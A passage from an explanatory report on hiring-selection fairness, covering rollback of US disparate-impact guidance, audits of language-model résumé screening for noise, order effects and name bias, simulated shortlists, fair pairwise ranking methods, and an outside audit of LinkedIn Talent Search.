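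The opinion would make lawsuits over unequal selection rates much harder to win. Courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. The person suing would have to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative would produce a smaller disparity and serve the employer equally well. Banding would often not qualify as such an alternative, because it usually lowers expected performance somewhat. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises a reply from former officials of the agencies involved. They say that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the law's two parts, on intentional discrimination and on unequal effects, as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

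The opinion does not bind the courts. As the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects. But federal agencies are acting on it. OPM, the government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

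For private employers, the EEOC's plans matter more. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency aimed to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, with effect from January 2027. Law360 reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. It would not change how other agencies interpret their versions of the guidelines, and it would not repeal the law on unequal effects, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Some states and cities, by contrast, are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

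Employers and courts can still compare selection rates without the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes such comparisons as a statistical method rather than a separate legal theory, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Losing the validation rules could matter more for score errors, because a validation study compares scores with later performance, which is how an employer would discover that a test is biased or unusually noisy for one group. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records, which they may still need to defend a test in court.

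## Audits of automated résumé scoring and talent search

Researchers can test software in ways they can't test recruiters. They can have a model score the same résumé repeatedly, or remove one qualification and leave everything else unchanged. Braun and colleagues had to infer noisy judgment from the kinds of jobs where callback gaps were large, but researchers can measure it directly in software.

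Most audits from 2025 and 2026 examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can fail to detect a qualification, give the same candidate different scores for no good reason, or score a whole group too low. Many of the models in these audits were small or outdated by late 2026, so their error rates are more representative of cheap screening tools than of the best available ones.

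### Qualifications that models miss

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified by design. Language models wrote résumés that met exactly the required qualifications in 186 real job descriptions. Removing one to three of these qualifications produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. Nine models then compared the résumés in each pair and could decline to choose. The ranges below cover résumés written by two models.

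| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

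On the hardest pairs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better candidate no more often than guessing would (50 percent), but it rarely preferred the weaker one. In 94 percent of its errors it declined to choose, as did every other model except Llama 3.1 8B in most of its errors. Declining does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but a top-k list has to put one candidate above the other, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that many applicants near a competitive cutoff differ by only one qualification. On real résumés, the models picked the better candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often.

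Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same method with 14 jobs in India and four models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They found that scores out of 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added, yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time. When the researchers asked for a checklist instead, MiniMax-M3 detected missing required qualifications only 26 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

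### Presentation order and score cutoffs

All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was listed second. Roy and colleagues reported a difference of 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was listed first. With four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last.

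Software that compares candidates in pairs may favor the one it receives second. If the order is random, this error is noise, and an employer can reduce it by running each comparison in both orders. If the order is alphabetical, the error disadvantages people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and it could bias rankings against some groups because surnames differ between groups.

Models also use the scale differently. Roy and colleagues found the cutoff score that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two, so a score of 65 would correspond to a yes from the first two models and a no from the others. This doesn't affect a top-k list from a single model, because only the order counts. But an employer who switches models and keeps the old pass mark could select far more or far fewer people, which could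 change the group shares. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-o3 disagreed on the final judgment for 39 percent of résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave the highest scores.

### Scores that change when the candidate doesn't

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept each candidate's qualifications fixed and changed only how the résumé presented them. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and produced four more versions of each résumé: a wordier one, one with paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. A program checked that each version kept the original facts. Six small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B) scored every résumé separately.

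The new presentation changed the outcome of 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons between two candidates. These changes include ties that became preferences and preferences that became ties, as well as swapped winners. Llama-3.1-8B was best at telling candidates apart, ranking the stronger one higher in 78 percent of pairs, but 30 percent of its comparisons still changed. Only 4 percent of a simple keyword-matching program's comparisons changed, partly because the new versions kept many of the keywords. That program put the stronger candidate first less than half the time, so stable results alone don't show that a system ranks candidates accurately.

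Scoring errors caused by a résumé's polish may not average out within a group. If members of one group more often pay for help with their résumés, a system that scores polished résumés higher will be biased in that group's favour. Scoring the same file again won't remove this bias.

Variation between runs is easier to treat as noise. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 models on the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. Each model scored three fictitious résumés under various names in three runs. Reliability, measured by how well the runs agreed, was at least 0.75 for ten models and at least 0.90 for three of those. It was 0.293 for Magistral, the slower model on Le Chat, and 0.083 for Grok 3.

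Grok 3's reliability was low probably because it gave nearly everyone the same score, since its repeated scores for the same résumé hardly varied. For a human resources job, it gave 92 to a human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. On two of the three résumés, Grok 3's scores did not change with the name, so it would have done well in an audit that tested only for group bias.

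Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, had a reliability above 0.90, even though its scores for the weakest résumé varied more than any other model's, with a standard deviation of almost 30 percent of their average. The three résumés differed so much in quality that even large errors seldom changed their order. The same errors would give a much lower reliability among applicants with similar résumés.

### The effect on a shortlist of ten

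Suppose 100 people apply for ten interviews, and the employer ranks them by one run of a model. Groups A and B have 50 applicants each and the same normal distribution of true quality. The only random error is noise between runs, which is normally distributed and equal in both groups. The reliabilities come from Webster's audit, and the rest is assumed. The results are averages calculated with formulas for large applicant pools.

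| Reliability | Shortlisted people who are truly in the top ten | People who would also make the list on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.293 (Magistral) | 3.5 | 2.1 |

At a reliability of 0.75, which Webster classes as good, about half the shortlist would change if the employer ran the tool again. Averaging three runs would raise the reliability to 0.90.

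The next table shows the effects of a minimum of five places for each group and of a bias, also assumed, of half a standard deviation of true quality against group A. It uses a reliability of 0.75. About five of the ten best applicants belong to each group.

| Errors and rule | Group A's places | Group A's five best who get in | Group B's five best who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, no minimum | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
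| Noise only, minimum of five each | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noise and bias, no minimum | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Noise and bias, minimum of five each | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The minimum removes the entire effect of the bias but does not reduce the noise. In each group, nearly two of the five best applicants are still left out, and a second run would leave out different people. When there is no bias, the minimum changes only how much group A's count varies. Without the minimum, chance would give group A three places or fewer in about one in six applicant pools.

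### Names and other signs of group

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for entry-level American jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer provide no evidence about bias. The other pairs can be split by which candidate got the callback. The last two rows below follow from the totals and gaps in the paper.

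| Model | Pairs with different answers | Only the white name called back | Only the Black name called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 | about 1,460 | about 2,180 | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 | about 190 | about 350 | 0.67 points for Black names |

Changing the name on a résumé altered Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 15 percent of pairs, but the gap in callback rates was only 3 points because most of these changes cancelled out. Comparing callback rates therefore measures only the systematic part of the name's effect.

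GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast by about 0.4. GPT-5.4-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b showed no clear racial gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. Castleman and colleagues similarly found that models chose white men least often when forced to pick between equally qualified candidates, although GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally. In Webster's audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the human resources résumé 15 points lower with a white man's name than with no name, and 3 to 6 points lower with names from the other groups.

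Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) got a different result in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They left names out of résumés and added languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteering typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. Across 18 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI, Mistral and Anthropic, the Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did best and the Malay and Indian versions did worst, in a fairly consistent order. Developers may have trained newer models not to penalise minority names in the United States without removing their response to subtler signs of ethnicity elsewhere. Some of the activities could also be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way.

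Whether instability itself differs by group is much less clear. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B summarise résumés under eight names, one for each combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary ended with a sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job. When two of the models scored the original résumés, some groups consistently scored higher. When they scored only the final sentence of Gemma's summaries, the group differences almost disappeared, but the scores depended more on the individual name. When Gemma scored these sentences, the scores for one résumé under the eight names differed by at least 2 points out of 10 in 21 percent of cases, up from 8 percent with the original résumés.

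Hispanic and Asian names often appeared among the largest changes in the wording of the summary's final sentence, but no group was especially likely to get the highest or lowest score. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name greatly changed the wording, the wording was also unstable when the model ran again with the same name. Results for résumés that listed more jobs were less stable, so a group whose members change jobs often could get noisier scores whatever their names.

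Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes, but a few large differences between individual names. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé, with two qualifications missing, at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues chose such examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that such gaps can occur, but not how often. None of these audits estimated reliability separately for each group, which the formula for group shares requires.

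There is also little evidence that scores are less stable near the top. The "tails" in the title of Nghiem and colleagues' paper refer to large changes in wording, not high scores. In their simulation, pass-or-fail decisions changed most often when the pass mark was moderate, between about 4 and 8 out of 10.

A small change in score can still matter more at the top of a ranking, as in the Singapore audit. For each job, Tan and colleagues had the models score 41 equally qualified versions of one résumé, which should all have tied for first. Each group had five versions. On average, a group had one among the top scorers for only about 30 percent of the jobs, and this rate differed by just 6 percentage points between the best and worst groups. A selector who took only the top scorers would have rejected most of these equally qualified candidates over small differences in score. A longer shortlist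 would have been less sensitive to those differences.

### Rankings built from pairwise comparisons

Some platforms ask people which of two candidates is better and combine many such answers into a ranking. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied what happens when the judges are biased and some candidates take part in more comparisons than others. They measured the error in each group's positions as

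error = √(sum of squared quality gaps over pairs in the wrong order / sum of squared quality gaps over all pairs)

counting every pair that includes at least one member of the group. In the first section's example, the true order is Ada (90), Ben (78), Cleo (76), Dan (65) and Eve (50), with Cleo and Eve in group A. If the final ranking swaps Cleo and Eve, group A still holds third and fifth place, and its exposure does not change. But its error is 0.53, compared with 0.30 for group B, because the swap also puts Dan on the wrong side of both women.

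In the simulations, both groups had the same distribution of skill, but judges saw one group as weaker. When candidates were chosen at random for comparison, the disadvantaged group ranked too low, but its positions were about as accurate as the other group's. When candidates already near the top were compared more often, the disadvantaged group's positions also became less accurate. The biased judgments placed its members lower, so they took part in fewer comparisons, and having less information about them added noise to their positions.

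Giving the disadvantaged group three times as many comparisons was an unreliable remedy. RankCentrality, a common ranking method, then moved the group's members towards the top and bottom of the ranking. This improved their exposure, but the effect faded as comparisons accumulated.

The fairness-aware methods repaired different parts of the problem:

| Method | Exposure | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups |
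|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR, applied after the ranking | Mostly repaired | Improved | Not repaired |
| EPIRA, which swaps candidates until exposure is close to equal | Repaired | Not improved | Not repaired |
| Fairness-Aware PageRank, which gives each group equal total weight | Slightly overcorrected | Improved | Mostly repaired |

FA\*IR improved accuracy because the groups were equally skilled and the bias was strong, so moving the disadvantaged group up brought the ranking closer to the true order. It could not fix the accuracy gap because it keeps the candidates within each group in their existing order, including any mistakes.

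Ahnert and colleagues then used 4,806 photographs of actors and other public figures. Crowdworkers had picked the older person in many pairs of these photographs. The sample had equal numbers of men and women of each age, but the workers tended to see women as younger, so ordinary methods placed too many men at the top and ranked women less accurately. The FA\*IR software could not handle a list this long, and Fairness-Aware PageRank overcorrected and ranked people less accurately than the ordinary methods. The bias was much weaker than in the simulations, and each pair was compared only once. A selector who doesn't know how biased the judges are can't tell in advance whether the correction will help.

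### An outside audit of LinkedIn's Talent Search

LinkedIn's Talent Search ranks candidates for recruiters, and LinkedIn has said it balances the results by gender. The company described its method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). If women make up a fraction p of the candidates who match a search, the first k results must include p × k women, rounded either up or down. For example, if 40 percent of matching candidates are women, ten of the first 25 results should be women. Scores determine the order only within each gender.

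LinkedIn measures success by skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the first k / group's share of all matching candidates)

Skew compares a group's share of the results with its share of the matching candidates, and zero means the two are equal. LinkedIn took the lower of the groups' skews in the first 100 results of each search, and reported that the average across searches improved from −0.259 to −0.011. At those averages, a group with 40 percent of the matching candidates would have had about 31 percent of the places before the change and 39.6 percent after it.

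For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited LinkedIn's search rankings in early 2025 without the company's permission. They used a low-cost version of the recruiting tool and guessed gender mainly from first names. In nearly every search written for a specific job, women's share of the first 25 results was below their share of all matching candidates. In the 12 searches with almost complete data, average skew was significantly worse than −0.011 at every cutoff they tested, from the first 25 results to the first 100.

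Part of the shortfall of women in the first 25 results is unavoidable because a list can only contain a whole number of women. If women are 30 percent of the pool, their proportional share of the first 25 is 7.5, but LinkedIn's rule allows seven, which is a skew of −0.069. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the best skew possible with whole numbers and still found too few women in the very top positions.

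The gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th result, which the auditors take as a sign that LinkedIn still applies some balancing. This evidence is weak because several of the searches returned fewer than 200 people. In those searches, the first 100 results include most of the pool, so their gender balance has to be close to the pool's under any ranking.

The outside auditors also repeated searches over five days. Women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 results after the first day. The auditors could not tell whether these women had found jobs or the ranking had changed. LinkedIn doesn't mention this kind of instability in its published audits, and counting the men and women in each day's results would miss it.

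Behzad and colleagues could see only people within three connections of their account and at most 1,000 per search. Their gender labels agreed with a manual check 95 percent of the time, but LinkedIn may use different labels. It may also have replaced its 2019 method. Because of these limits, the audit can't establish why recruiters using this version of the tool saw too few women on the first page, but it is still fairly good evidence that they did.

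LinkedIn has better data but has checked its own work. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company said it would explore having vetted outside experts assess its methods. The paper's case study covers a different product, which suggests profiles similar to the one a member is viewing.

Neither side tested whether the best-qualified women and men came first within their own group. LinkedIn's score combines estimated qualification with the chance that a candidate will reply to a recruiter, and outsiders can't separate the two. The company tested ranking quality offline on simulated candidates with randomly assigned relevance scores, which it treated as correct.
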